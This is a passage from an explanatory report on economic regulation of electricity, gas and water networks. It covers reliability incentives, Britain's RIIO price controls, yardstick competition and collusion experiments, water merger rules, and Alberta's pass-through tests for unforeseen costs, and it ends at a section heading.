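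However, the states did not choose their rules at random, as was also true of their rules for telephone companies. A regulator that insists on penalties may also inspect more closely or answer complaints faster, and any improvement from that work would then look like an effect of the penalties. Many American utilities also merged or restructured in the 1990s, which may have affected repair crews under any form of price control.

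Malla, in *The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, compared utilities with and without quality standards, using data on 62 utilities in 19 states from 1998 to 2011. The standards carried penalties or, less often, rewards. Customers of utilities with standards were without power for an average of 108 minutes a year, compared with 144 for the others, a difference of 25%. After Malla controlled for utility size, customer density, the share of lines underground and sales per customer, the effect of a standard fell to just under 4%. The effect on the number of power cuts was not statistically significant.

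So the standards account for an estimated 6 minutes or so of the 36-minute gap, assuming that any lasting differences Malla did not measure were unrelated to them. The true effect could be larger if regulators imposed standards mainly on their worst utilities, or smaller if stricter regulators were more likely to adopt them. Malla also found that utilities with standards spent more per customer on operations and maintenance, which is how one would expect a standard to work. The figures exclude major storms, so they don't measure preparation for disasters.

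### Italy, Latin America and Ontario

Since 2000, Italy's regulator has rewarded or penalised electricity distributors based on how long power cuts last. It set separate targets for more than 300 areas, grouped by population density, and required faster improvement where service was worst. The average customer was without power for roughly three hours a year in the late 1990s and about one hour by the mid-2000s. Part of that fall might have happened anyway, because Italy started from a poor position. The scheme covered the whole country, so there were no similar Italian areas outside it for comparison.

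The spending of the largest distributor, which delivered 86% of the country's electricity, is better evidence that the rewards and penalties affected investment. From 2004 to 2009, the rewards and penalties for its different areas helped to predict its later capital spending, but its capital spending did not predict the rewards and penalties. The response also depended on how good an area's service already was. Italian distributors could recover approved capital spending from customers and earn a return on it, so they bore little of its cost. A rate equal to the full value of an avoided minute of interruption can then lead a company to build too much. The fall in minutes lost cannot show whether this happened in Italy, because that depends on what the last improvements cost.

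Comparing countries is one way around the lack of a control group. In *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services*, Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues (2023) used data on 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean from 2003 to 2019 to estimate how economic incentives affect the frequency and duration of power cuts. The sample contains far more variety than a single country can offer, but the countries also differ in income, climate, ownership and electricity theft, and any of these can affect both reliability and the regulator's ability to enforce a penalty. A regulator that introduces payments also usually improves the records at the same time, as Ofgem did, and more complete records make service look worse just as the incentive begins.

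Ontario relies on publicity instead. The Ontario Energy Board has capped the prices of most local distributors since the early 2000s and requires them to report how often and for how long their customers lose power. Since 2014 it has published a yearly scorecard for each distributor, but missing a reliability target does not trigger an automatic penalty. Every distributor has to publish its results, so there is no comparison group for measuring the scorecards' effect. Municipalities also own most of the distributors, and voters complain to the town council about outages. This gives managers a reason to maintain the network that a private company under the same price cap would not have.

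## Setting outputs and funding innovation: Britain's RIIO price controls

Interruption payments corrected one weakness of the price cap, for a kind of quality that is easy to count. In 2010, Ofgem decided to apply the same idea to most of what energy networks do by replacing RPI-X with RIIO, short for "revenue = incentives + innovation + outputs". RIIO has covered transmission and gas networks since 2013 and electricity distributors since 2015.

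### Why Ofgem replaced RPI-X

Ofgem reviewed RPI-X between 2008 and 2010. The system had cut costs, but the networks now had to connect wind farms and prepare for electric cars, and Ofgem expected them to need about £32 billion of investment by 2020. A five-year cap gave companies little reason to plan beyond the next review or try anything new. Ajayi, Anaya and Pollitt (2021), in *Incentive regulation, productivity growth and environmental effects*, add that RPI-X could encourage companies to shift spending towards capital.

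The change to RIIO was smaller than the new name suggests. Joskow points out that British distributors already faced more than a simple price cap in the 2000s. They had been paid for reliability since 2002, and from 2005 Ofgem also rewarded accurate forecasts and funded research. RIIO combined these schemes, lengthened the control from five years to eight and tied revenue to a published list of outputs.

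The name isn't a formula that anyone can calculate with. Leaving out tax and some smaller items, Ofgem works out revenue like this:

**revenue = part of this year's spending + depreciation + return on the rate base + incentive payments + innovation funding**

The first three terms are the familiar cost-of-service calculation.

### One budget for all spending

Under RIIO, Ofgem gives each company a single allowance for totex, which is operating and capital spending combined. A fixed percentage of totex enters the rate base, whatever the company spends the money on. This largely removes the company's reason to prefer capital spending.

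In the tree-cutting example, insulated wires cost £2.5m more than trimming over 30 years, but they earned shareholders £5.4m above the cost of capital, while trimming earned them nothing. If 70% of all spending now enters the rate base for 30 years, trimming earns about £3.5m and the wires £3.8m. A company that also bears half of the extra £2.5m will then choose to trim.

The company and its customers still share any difference between the allowance and actual spending. The company's share, called the incentive power, is 39% from 2026 for National Gas, which runs the high-pressure gas network. If National Gas underspends by £10m, it keeps £3.9m, whether it found a cheaper method or didn't do the work.

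### Paying for honest forecasts

A company that expects to share its savings wants a large allowance, so it has a reason to exaggerate its costs. In 2004, Ofgem tried to remove that reason with a menu. Consultants estimated each distributor's capital spending, and Ofgem called their estimate 100. A company that forecast more got a larger allowance, but it kept a smaller share of any saving and received a smaller fixed payment, which could be negative. These are three of the options, with the company's total gain or loss for three levels of actual spending:

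| Company's forecast | Allowance | Share kept | Fixed payment | Gain if it spends 100 | Gain if it spends 120 | Gain if it spends 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | 40% | 2.5 | **4.5** | −3.5 | −11.5 |
| 120 | 110 | 30% | 0.6 | 3.6 | **−2.4** | −8.4 |
| 140 | 115 | 20% | −2.4 | 0.6 | −3.4 | **−7.4** |

A company that expects to spend 120 does best by forecasting 120. It still loses money, because Ofgem thinks 120 is too much, but it would lose more by forecasting 100 or 140. The honest forecast gives the best result in every column.

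This works only if the company cannot influence the figure Ofgem calls 100. If a high forecast persuades the consultants to raise their estimate, the company again profits from exaggerating. The consultants needed the companies' data, so Ofgem could never fully rule this out. Ofgem dropped the menu for the controls that began in 2021.

Its replacement, the Business Plan Incentive, rewards or penalises a company for the quality of its plan and the efficiency of the costs in it. According to Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025), which sets out the transmission and gas controls for 2026 to 2031, the results ranged from a £16.8m penalty for SGN to a £26.1m reward for Cadent, both gas distributors.

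These scores depend heavily on Ofgem's own cost model. In the draft decision, Northern Gas Networks gained 0.373 percentage points of return for how its costs compared with other companies'. In the final decision it lost 0.004 percentage points, after Ofgem had received new cost data and corrected an error in the model. The difference was worth roughly £22m over five years. The company also argued that the scheme rewards ambitious forecasts and gives little weight to whether a company has kept its earlier promises. Ofgem kept the design because the companies had already written their plans, so a change could no longer affect them.

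### Outputs, and returning money for work not done

Ofgem uses several tools to stop companies from saving money by neglecting their networks. Licence obligations are minimum standards, and a company that breaks one may face enforcement action. Financial incentives reward companies for beating a target, such as one for power cuts, and penalise them for missing it. Where Ofgem cannot set a reliable target or put a value on the result, it may publish the company's performance without attaching a financial reward or penalty.

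A price control deliverable ties part of the allowance to a particular piece of work. Suppose a company receives £20m to protect a substation from intruders and never does the work. Under the ordinary 50% sharing of underspending, it would keep £10m, but if the work is a deliverable, it returns the full £20m.

The refund is automatic for simple, repeated work such as buying electric vans, for which Ofgem sets a standard cost for each type of vehicle. For large projects, Ofgem assesses what the company delivered and then decides how much to take back. Electricity North West's current deliverables include 2,200 sensors that detect faults on local lines. By March 2025 it had installed 46% of them and spent 44% of the money.

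Deliverables can discourage better ideas if Ofgem defines them too narrowly. UK Power Networks has saved money by reinforcing some old wooden poles instead of replacing them. If Ofgem had paid for a fixed number of new poles, it would have treated the reinforced ones as a failure to deliver. But if it pays for "safe poles", someone has to check whether a reinforced pole is as safe as a new one.

### Measuring risk before equipment fails

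The Network Asset Risk Metric tries to solve this problem by measuring how much danger a company removes, whichever method it uses. For each piece of equipment, the basic calculation is:

**risk = probability of failure × cost of the consequences**

Suppose a transformer has a 2% chance of failing this year, and a failure would cost £5m in damage, injuries and lost supply, so its risk is £100,000 a year. Replacing it cuts the probability to 0.2% and the risk to £10,000, which earns the company credit for £90,000. Replacing an identical transformer that serves a few farms might earn a tenth of that. The company therefore has a reason to start with the equipment whose failure would do the most harm, and it gets credit before anything has failed. The current version of the measure adds up the risk reduction over many years.

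This makes some of the hidden maintenance work visible, but the result depends on the company's own inspections. A company that records a sound transformer as worn out can claim credit for replacing it. Ofgem wants yearly audits of a sample of equipment to check that the records are accurate, complete and recent.

Setting the refund is also difficult, because some risk is much cheaper to remove than the rest. Suppose a company receives £100m to remove 1,000 units of risk in two programmes:

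| Programme | Risk removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Switchgear | 600 units | £30m |
| Underground cables | 400 units | £70m |

The average cost is £0.1m a unit. If the company skips the cables, it avoids spending £70m, but a refund at the average cost takes back only £40m. The remaining £30m looks like an efficiency saving, and at an incentive power of 50% the company keeps £15m of it.

Ofgem already calculates the refund separately for different categories of equipment, which reduces this problem. From 2026, it will use a formula only for projects with one type of equipment, and it will check the result against actual costs. It will assess complex projects individually, some of them halfway through the price control.

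According to Ajayi and colleagues, a company under the first RIIO transmission price control gained 2.5% of the value of the difference if it removed more risk than it had promised, and lost 2.5% if it removed less. That is small compared with the savings from postponing work, so the refund has to provide most of the protection.

The measure also needs a sound plan to start from. Ofgem has excluded National Grid's transmission business from the main scheme for 2026 to 2031 because of concerns about how the company chooses which equipment to work on first. It will instead have deliverables with tighter controls.

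### Why research needs its own money

A price cap rewards savings that arrive quickly. Suppose a distributor spends £3m on a trial at the start of a five-year control. From the fifth year, the new method saves £1m a year for 20 years, which has a present value of £9.6m at a 5.5% discount rate. With an incentive power of 50%, the company pays £1.5m of the cost. It keeps half of one year's saving, worth £0.38m, before the price review, after which customers receive all of it. So the company turns down a project worth three times its cost. Some research helps other networks or reduces pollution but earns the company nothing.

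Ofgem therefore funds research separately. It began in 2005 with a scheme worth up to 0.5% of a distributor's revenue, and added the Low Carbon Networks Fund, worth about £500m, in 2010. Two main schemes operate now:

- **The Network Innovation Allowance** pays 90% of the cost of small, early projects that the company chooses itself. The company in the example would pay £0.3m for its trial and gain £0.38m, so it would go ahead.
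- **The Strategic Innovation Fund** is a competition for larger projects, which have to pass a feasibility stage and an experimental stage before they receive money for a full demonstration. It began in 2021 with a budget of £450m over five years.

Ofgem reports that electricity distributors spent £12.3m under the allowance in 2024/25, or about 0.3% of their annual spending. The competitive fund had committed £64.3m to 38 projects led by distributors, and 85% of it went to nine demonstrations. Partners and companies contributed another £13.6m.

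A company that pays only a tenth of the cost may fund trials with little chance of success, so Ofgem requires it to publish what it learns and avoid repeating other companies' work. Under the usual terms, whoever invents something during a funded project owns it, but other British networks can use it on their own systems without paying royalties. The network companies lose little from this because they do not compete with each other, but it may matter more to an equipment maker that hoped to sell the invention to all of them. Customers, who paid for most of the research, own none of it and benefit only if it lowers their bills or improves their service.

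The consultancies Pöyry and Ricardo evaluated the Low Carbon Networks Fund for Ofgem in 2016 and estimated that its projects could bring benefits of 4.5 to 6.5 times their cost. This forecast assumes that companies across Britain adopt the results. That assumption is the weakest part of the estimate, because at the next price review companies still lose most of the saving from a method that works.

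Productivity figures show no breakthrough so far. Ajayi and colleagues found that electricity networks' productivity grew by only about 1% a year between 1990/91 and 2018/19. Counting improvements in service quality can change the figure for distributors by about a percentage point. Ordinary productivity measures also miss much of what the funded research was for, such as connecting more wind power.

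### High returns in the first period

Ofgem set the first RIIO controls assuming that shareholders needed a return of roughly 6% to 7% a year after inflation. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported in 2020 that electricity network companies were earning about 9%. The charity Citizens Advice had estimated in 2017 that energy networks would make £7.5 billion in unjustified profit over the eight years of the controls.

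Some of the extra profit rewarded real savings, as intended. But Ofgem had also set some easy targets and allowed for larger increases in wages and material prices than occurred. Companies gained from these errors without doing anything, and they gained for longer because the control lasted eight years.

Ofgem returned to five years for the controls that began in 2021 and 2023. The shorter period limits the cost of a bad forecast but weakens the incentive to save. With an incentive power of 50%, a company that finds a permanent saving at the start of a control keeps about 17% of its value if the control lasts eight years and about 12% if it lasts five. Ofgem now also adjusts allowances as input prices change, which deals with one source of error without shortening the control.

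Ofgem expected companies to keep beating their targets, so it cut the return it allowed their shareholders by 0.25 percentage points. SSEN Transmission's *CMA Final Determinations* (2021) reports that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which hears appeals against price controls, rejected this "outperformance wedge".

### Electricity distribution since 2023

In the first two years of the current distribution control, companies spent £8.2 billion, about 5% less than their allowances. They had also fallen behind on asset risk. Steady progress would have taken them to 40% of their five-year targets by March 2025, but the six company groups had delivered between 22% and 36%. The table compares this with two kinds of spending, using Ofgem's figures:

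| Company group | Replacing and refurbishing equipment, compared with allowance | Repairs, tree-cutting and other daily operations, compared with allowance | Share of asset-risk target delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Grid | +5% | 0% | 36% |
| SSEN | −6% | 0% | 30% |
| SP Energy Networks | −11% | +6% | 28% |
| UK Power Networks | −12% | +15% | 28% |
| Electricity North West | −15% | +6% | 26% |
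| Northern Powergrid | −40% | +32% | 22% |

The groups that fell furthest behind on replacement tended to overspend most on daily operations, as one would expect if companies put off replacing old equipment and then had to keep repairing it. But two years is a short time for such damage to appear, and storms could produce the same pattern by causing faults and drawing crews away from planned work. Companies also blame shortages of contractors, wooden poles and transformers. Northern Powergrid reports that the price of one type of large transformer has risen 230%.

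Every group forecasts that it will meet its asset-risk target by March 2028. To do so, Northern Powergrid would have to increase its annual progress from 11% of its target to 26%. Because the target covers the whole five years, a company that catches up in time need not return any money, although its customers will have faced extra risk until then.

Environmental results were also poor. Twelve of the 14 networks missed at least one target for their carbon footprint, leaks of insulating oil from old cables, or leaks of sulphur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas. Companies do not gain or lose money based on these targets. They had replaced only 83 of the 547 km of oil-filled cable they planned to replace by 2028.

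It is tempting to conclude that companies neglect whatever they are not paid for. The ratings for 2024/25 do not support such a simple conclusion:

| Targets | Money attached? | Clearly missed |
|---|---|---|
| Number and length of power cuts | Yes | 14 of 28 |
| Environment | No | 17 of 39 |
| Safety | No | 0 of 14 |

The count of 12 networks includes near misses, and each network had up to three environmental targets it could miss. Counting only clear misses, companies did slightly worse on the power-cut targets, which had money attached, than on the environmental ones. Ofgem deliberately set hard power-cut targets, while companies set their own environmental and safety targets and rated themselves against them. National Grid rated safety at its four networks as a near miss, although the group's rate of injuries causing lost time was 0.18 against a target of 0.10. A fair test would compare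 targets of similar difficulty, some with money attached and some without.

### Decisions for 2026 onwards

The latest controls for transmission and gas began in April 2026. Ofgem approved £28.7 billion in advance: £14.8 billion for gas distribution, £10.7 billion for electricity transmission and £3.2 billion for gas transmission. It expects network charges for a typical household to rise by about £108 a year by 2031, partly offset by about £80 of savings elsewhere on the bill.

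Electricity transmission may need more than £70 billion over the five years, so most of the money is outside the new advance allowance. Ofgem approved some of it under earlier schemes and will approve the rest as projects become more certain. Waiting avoids having to guess the cost of power lines before they are designed. It also moves the system back towards cost-of-service regulation, because Ofgem knows more about what each project will cost when it sets the allowance.

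Innovation funding continues, but Xoserve (2025), which provides data services to the gas industry, complained that Ofgem's limits on low-carbon research would delay a cleaner gas network. The government has not yet decided the gas network's future role, so customers could pay for research that nobody uses.

Ofgem also reduced cost allowances by 1% a year because it believed even the most efficient company could keep improving. This rate is close to the long-run productivity growth that Ajayi and colleagues found for electricity networks. Five gas distribution companies appealed, arguing that they could not escape the wider slowdown in British productivity. No transmission company appealed, according to GEMA, Ofgem's governing body. In August 2026, the CMA provisionally found that Ofgem was not wrong on any of the grounds (*Summary of provisional determinations*, 2026). It issued its final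 determinations on 29 October (*Energy licence modification appeals 2026*, 2026).

The next control, for electricity distribution, runs from April 2028 to March 2033. Ofgem has already decided its method. One important change, described in Oxera's *Ofgem’s RIIO-ED3 SSMD*, is that all distributors will base their plans on regional forecasts from NESO, the electricity system operator. Companies will have less room to inflate their demand forecasts, but they still know more than Ofgem about the condition of their cables. Their business plans are due at the end of 2026, and Ofgem expects to publish draft decisions in summer 2027.

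## Setting allowances by comparison when there are few firms

A company whose allowance depends on its own figures has a reason to exaggerate its costs. Yardstick competition avoids this by setting the allowance from other companies' costs. This method needs several companies doing similar work, and many regulators oversee only a few.

### Paying each firm the others' costs

Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed a rule for identical local monopolies. In its simplest form, the regulator pays each firm the average cost of the others:

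**firm's allowance = total cost of the other firms / (number of firms − 1)**

Suppose firms A, B and C each serve 1 million customers for £100m a year, including a normal return, so each has an allowance of £100m. Then A finds a way to do the same work for £94m:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £94m | £100m | £100m |
| Allowance | £100m | £97m | £97m |
| Extra profit | +£6m | −£3m | −£3m |

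A keeps the full £6m because its allowance does not depend on its own cost, and it keeps this advantage beyond the next price review, until the other firms match its costs. Once all three firms have costs of £94m, every allowance is also £94m, and customers receive the whole saving.

Shleifer's rule avoids the price cap's trade-off between strong incentives and high profits because it gives an incentive power of 1 but leaves no extra profit once the firms have caught up. Until then, the regulator must be willing to let B and C lose money, since a firm that expects a rescue has little reason to improve.

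Some regulators set each firm's allowance at the average of all the firms' costs, including its own. If one of three equal firms saves £6m, its own allowance falls by £2m, so it keeps only £4m. With n equal firms, the incentive power, or the share of a saving that the firm keeps, is 1 − 1/n. If the regulator weights the average by size, a firm with half the customers keeps half of what it saves.

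### Allowing for different conditions

Brown and Sappington mention that real networks differ in terrain, climate, customer density and the prices companies pay for labour and materials. Suppose C's customers live in scattered hill villages, so C needs 40,000 km of line where A and B need 20,000 km, and must spend at least £120m. Under the simple rule, C receives only £100m, a £20m loss that no manager could prevent. A and B receive £110m each, £10m more than they need.

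Regulators usually correct for this with regression, which estimates how costs vary with measurable conditions. The result might be:

**predicted cost = £80 × customers + £1,000 × kilometres of line**

The equation predicts £100m for A and B and £120m for C. A fourth firm, D, has 1 million customers and 30,000 km of line, so its predicted cost is £110m. If D spends £121m, it looks 10% too expensive. The excess may be waste, or it may come from something the equation leaves out, such as salt air that corrodes D's equipment.

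Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, relies heavily on such equations. Ofwat (2022) names four main influences on water companies' costs: scale, population density, terrain and the complexity of the work. Comparisons determine more than 80% of costs. Ofwat then asks companies to catch up with an efficient one. In past reviews it has used the median company, the upper quartile and the fourth most efficient company as the benchmark.

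Frontier methods estimate the lowest achievable cost directly. One of them, data envelopment analysis, compares D with the cheapest combination of other firms that does at least as much work. An equal mix of A and C serves 1 million customers over 30,000 km of line for £110m, so D's efficiency score is 91%. The method counts all of D's excess cost as waste, even if a bad year for storms caused it. Stochastic frontier analysis splits the excess into luck and inefficiency, but the split depends on assumptions about how each varies between firms.

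Filippini, Greene and Masiero (2016), in *Persistent and transient productive inefficiency in a regulated industry*, modelled a regulator that assumes a firm can remove all its inefficiency at once, when part of it takes years to remove. In the model, the regulator sets the price cap too low and the firm responds by cutting quality. Their data on 28 New Zealand electricity distributors gave only weak support for the link with quality.

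### When one firm cuts quality

Now suppose that all three firms again face the same conditions, but A saves its £6m by dismissing repair crews. Longer power cuts cost its customers £9m a year. The regulator's cost figures are the same as when A worked more efficiently, so A gains £6m and the allowances of B and C fall by £3m each.

If C copies A, B's allowance falls to £94m, and B loses £6m a year by keeping its crews. If B cuts its crews too, no firm makes extra profit, and each firm's customers save £6m on their bills but bear £9m of harm from extra power cuts.

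Low costs and good service do not always go together in practice. Ofwat (2024) describes SES Water, a small company south of London, as highly inefficient on cost but a high performer in many areas of service. South West Water helped to set the efficiency benchmark at two price reviews, yet was the industry's worst performer on pollution incidents. (The pollution came from its sewage business, so this does not show that it saved money on water by polluting.)

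One remedy is to count customers' losses from power cuts as a cost:

**firm's allowance = average of the others' (cost + outage losses) − its own outage losses**

If power cuts initially cost each firm's customers £20m a year, the rule has these effects on profit:

| How A saves £6m | What the regulator compares | A's extra profit | B's and C's extra profit, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works more efficiently | Cost only | +£6m | −£3m |
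| Dismisses repair crews | Cost only | +£6m | −£3m |
| Works more efficiently | Cost plus outage losses | +£6m | −£3m |
| Dismisses repair crews | Cost plus outage losses | −£3m | +£1.5m |

Norway's regulator includes customers' outage losses when it compares distributors. Christian Growitsch and colleagues examined the policy in 2010 and found that it had done little to improve the distributors' cost efficiency. The method also needs a reliable price for lost power.

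The alternative is to treat reliability as an output, like customers served, and compare a firm only with others that are at least as reliable. In 2005, Dimitrios Giannakis, Tooraj Jamasb and Michael Pollitt did this for British electricity distributors, using data from the 1990s. They found that the firms with the lowest costs did not necessarily have the best service, and that efficiency scores changed considerably once quality was included. This approach doesn't require a price for power cuts, but it leaves fewer firms to compare with. If D has the fewest power cuts, no mix of A and C can match it, and D scores 100% however much it wastes. With three firms and three outputs, each firm may be best on at least one output and score 100% for the same reason.

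Comparison can even improve quality if the regulator has some measure of it. In *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002), the regulator cannot tell whether a firm's costs are high because of bad conditions or poor effort. To limit the profit firms make from this ignorance, it accepts lower quality and less cost-cutting than it would like. Comparing firms reveals the conditions they share, so the regulator can ask for higher quality and more cost-cutting.

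The best-known use of a yardstick did not produce the expected fall in quality. From 1983, Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, paid hospitals a fixed rate for each diagnosis, based on average national costs. Tangerås reports that the average hospital stay fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, with no sign that hospitals were discharging sicker patients. But a hospital is paid for each patient it attracts, so it has a reason to protect its reputation. An electricity network lacks this incentive because its customers are captive.

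None of these corrections accounts for neglect that nobody has measured. If A stops inspecting its transformers, B and C lose part of the allowance they need for their own inspections, perhaps years before A has more power cuts.

### What each lost comparator costs

Fewer firms also make the benchmark less certain. Suppose firms' costs, after adjustment for their conditions, have a standard deviation of 10%. The usual 95% margin of error for their average is:

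| Number of firms | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 17 | ±5% |
| 16 | ±5% |
| 8 | ±8% |
| 4 | ±16% |
| 3 | ±25% |
| 2 | ±90% |

Losing the first firm from the comparison hardly affects the average, but losing the last few makes it almost useless. Regression needs even more firms, because each condition in the equation uses up a data point. An equation with three coefficients fits three firms perfectly, so it cannot show that any of them is inefficient. Using several years of data helps less than it seems to, since a firm with high costs one year usually has high costs the next.

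Ofwat examined these losses when Pennon, which owns South West Water, bought SES Water in January 2024. The purchase would reduce Ofwat's comparators from 17 to 16. Pennon's consultants, Oxera, estimated that losing any one company would raise the models' standard error by no more than 5%. Ofwat checked 24 equations for each of 15 other companies and found that removing SES made 204 of the 360 predictions less precise. The rest did not become less precise, partly because SES was so unusual that the group was more uniform without it.

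The merger also showed that the benchmark can fall merely because there are fewer companies. The upper quartile is the fifth-cheapest company when there are 17, but with 16 it lies a quarter of the way from the fifth to the fourth. If those two have costs of £100 and £96 per customer, the benchmark falls from £100 to £99 although no company has become more efficient. Oxera treated such a fall as a benefit to customers. Ofwat reasonably rejected this because the merger had provided no new information about how cheaply anyone could supply water.

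### The English water merger rules

English law protects comparators directly. The CMA, Britain's competition authority, must refer a merger of two water companies for an in-depth investigation if each has turnover above £10m, unless the merger is unlikely to harm Ofwat's ability to make comparisons or the benefits to customers outweigh the harm. Ordinary merger control is meant to prevent the loss of competition, but companies that serve different regions hardly compete.

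The rules set no fixed price on a comparator. Its value depends on what the regulator would lose:

- An efficient company may set the cost benchmark, so losing it can raise bills across the country.
- A company with good service may set the targets for others. Ofwat expected weaker targets in several areas without SES.
- An unusual company helps the regulator to estimate the effect of local conditions. When Pennon bought Bristol Water in 2021, Ofwat expected to find it harder to measure how population density affects costs.

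The harm from a merger falls on customers of every water company, while the savings go mainly to customers of the two that merge. If allowances rose by 0.5% across an industry that spends £5 billion a year, the increase would cost £25 million a year, and a small merger might not save that much.

The CMA (2015) provisionally cleared Pennon's purchase of Bournemouth Water because 17 comparators would remain, and it later confirmed the decision. In *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024), however, the CMA found a realistic prospect that Pennon's purchase of SES would harm Ofwat's comparisons. Pennon avoided an in-depth investigation by promising to report SES's data separately, so that Ofwat could keep a separate price control for it, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2024).

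In April 2025, Ofwat simplified its method by cutting the number of criteria from seven to four. Energy networks in Great Britain have had a similar regime since 2023. Oxera's *Water mergers* reports that the first case under the energy regime was the purchase of Electricity North West's parent by Iberdrola, which already owned SP Energy Networks. The purchase reduced the number of groups that own Britain's electricity distributors from six to five.

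### Collusion in the laboratory

With few firms, there is also a risk that they will all keep their costs high. If A, B and C all let costs rise to £110m, each receives £110m under Shleifer's rule. The managers can do this without fixing prices or signing an agreement, as long as none of them cuts costs.

*Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2004) tested for collusion with pairs of Dutch students, who chose cost levels over 50 rounds without talking to each other. Higher costs brought a "benefit of slack", representing an easier life for managers. Each player's price cap was the other player's cost in one version and the average of both costs in the other. Theory predicted that players who did not cooperate would choose costs of 4 under the first rule and about 13 under the second, while players who colluded fully would choose 20 under either.

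Players colluded perfectly in an average of 27 rounds under the first rule and 11 under the second. Total welfare reached 76% of its maximum under the first and 88% under the second, the reverse of the predicted order. Competing firms earn so little profit under Shleifer's rule that they have more to gain from colluding. The rule may also make cooperation easier to signal, because a player that raises its own cost helps only the other player.

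Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, let players chat before each round. These are their results for two firms, one twice the size of the other, where full collusion gives a price of 12:

| Price cap based on | Predicted price without collusion | Actual average price | Rounds with full collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other firm's cost | 1.0 | 9.8 | 56% |
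| Average weighted by size | 6.7 | 10.8 | 43% |
| Simple average | 6.0 | 11.0 | 71% |
| The lowest cost | 12.0 | 11.7 | 92% |

The last rule, which sounds the toughest, did worst because the lowest-cost firm sets its own price cap and so gains nothing by cutting costs further. Across all the industry structures tested, prices were somewhat lower under Shleifer's rule (9.7) than under the weighted average (10.3), but the difference was only marginally significant. Under Shleifer's rule, pairs colluded fully in 64% of rounds and groups of three in 44%.

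The two experiments gave different results on which rule is better, but in both, collusion eliminated most of the gain that theory predicts from Shleifer's rule. Real companies might collude less than students in a laboratory because they face auditors and competition law. But they also deal with each other for decades, which makes collusion easier to sustain. Chong and Huet (2006) found in theory that a regulator can make collusion harder by rewarding a firm that reveals the truth.

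### When two or three firms remain, or only one

A regulator with too few firms to compare with each other, as might be the case with frontier AI developers, needs another source of comparison, and the obvious one is foreign companies. Ofwat considers foreign water companies poor substitutes for domestic ones because geography, the environment and regulation differ too much. A foreign company may also have low costs because its regulator tolerates neglect.

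Reporting parts of a company separately, as Pennon agreed to do with SES, preserves the data for comparison but only some of the incentive to cut costs. If one owner holds both A and B, a £6m saving at A cuts B's allowance by £3m, so the owner keeps only half. An owner of all three firms keeps none of the saving, as under cost-of-service regulation. The effect is small in an industry with many companies: an owner of two out of 17 equal companies would still keep 94%. But the owner can also move shared costs, such as computer systems, from one division to another.

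With only one firm, the regulator can base the allowance on the firm's own past costs. These reflect local conditions well, but every saving then lowers the firm's future allowance, which is the problem Shleifer's rule was meant to solve. Past neglect also looks like efficiency. If a company has trimmed too few trees for ten years, its past costs will make it seem to need little money for trimming.

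The remaining option is an engineering model, which estimates what an efficient company would spend to serve the same customers. Chile has used one in electricity distribution since the 1980s. Sweden tried one in the 2000s but gave it up after long court disputes with the companies. Such a model can leave out the constraints of a network built piece by piece over a century, and small changes in its assumptions can change the allowance by millions. Its advantage for safety is that the regulator can include the cost of an inspection every four years and keep it in the allowance even if every other company stops inspecting.

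## Paying for required safety work outside the price cap

A company's allowance can cover safety work known at the price review, but new safety duties often arrive between reviews. Brown and Sappington give the example of a government that suddenly orders better network security because the risk of a terrorist attack has risen. Suppose the order costs a company £10m halfway through a five-year price cap. With an incentive power of 50%, the company bears £5m of that and may postpone other maintenance to try to recover the money. Regulators therefore often fund such duties separately.

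### Alberta's five tests

The Canadian province of Alberta caps the prices of its electricity and gas distributors, but its regulator can adjust them through a "Z factor" when an outside event changes a company's costs. The Alberta Utilities Commission's *Z Factor Application for Recovery of 2016 Regional Municipality of Wood Buffalo* (2018) sets out five tests, and a claim has to pass all of them:

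1. An event outside management's control caused the cost.
2. The cost is material, meaning large enough to have a significant influence on the company.
3. The event has no significant influence on the inflation figure in the price-cap formula.
4. The company spent the money prudently.
5. The impact was unforeseen.

The rule also works in reverse, so customers get a refund if an outside event cuts the company's costs.

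Brown and Sappington explain the reasons for most of these tests. Without the first, a company could ask customers to pay for its managers' mistakes, and a regulator could confiscate the savings from good management. A foreseen cost does not qualify because it belongs in the original allowance. The materiality test means the regulator does not have to hold a hearing on every small claim. The inflation test stops customers from paying twice for a cost that has already raised the price index.

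Alberta's materiality threshold is a change of 0.4 percentage points in the return on shareholders' capital, which the commission applies to each year separately. For a company with £425m of shareholders' capital, that is £1.7m. A £10m duty is well above the threshold if the company counts it all as one year's operating cost. If the company instead spends the £10m on equipment that lasts 20 years, the first-year cost is about £1.05m at a 5.5% cost of capital, which is below the threshold. Several small duties could also each fall below the threshold but together cost a company a good deal.

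The commission applied the tests after a wildfire in May 2016 forced everyone out of Fort McMurray for a month. ATCO Gas claimed C$11.2m, made up of C$9.2m in operating costs, C$1.9m in lost revenue and C$0.1m for the first-year cost of new equipment. The commission found that the claim met all five tests but ordered some adjustments to the amount. It treated the fire as unforeseen because of its specific timing and location.

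It also had to decide who should pay for C$1.2m of destroyed equipment. It found that the fire resembled natural events the company had already considered in a 2009 study of how long its equipment would last, so customers had to keep paying for the destroyed equipment too. Both rulings are defensible, but together they show that whether an event is "unforeseen" depends on how precisely one describes it. A security order that follows years of warnings would raise the same problem.

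The first test can also be too generous. A safety regulator may order a company to replace equipment because the company neglected it, so an outside order can result from the company's own conduct. Even when a company has no control over a duty, its managers usually have some control over the cost, because they choose the design and the contractor. *Alternative Forms of Regulation*, a guide to the literature from the Regulation Body of Knowledge, summarises advice from Richard Green and Martin Rodriguez Pardina to allow pass-through for large, uncertain costs outside the company's control, if customers can bear the risk better than the company can. A new tax fits that description better than a required safety fence, because the company can influence what the fence costs.

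Alberta has a separate reopener for cases where the whole plan has gone wrong. It applies when a company's return is five percentage points above or below the approved level. The Alberta Utilities Commission used this power to review ATCO's electricity and gas businesses in *AUC-Initiated Review Under the Reopener Provision of the 2018-2022 Performance-Based Regulation Plans* (2024).

### Five ways to fund a £10m duty

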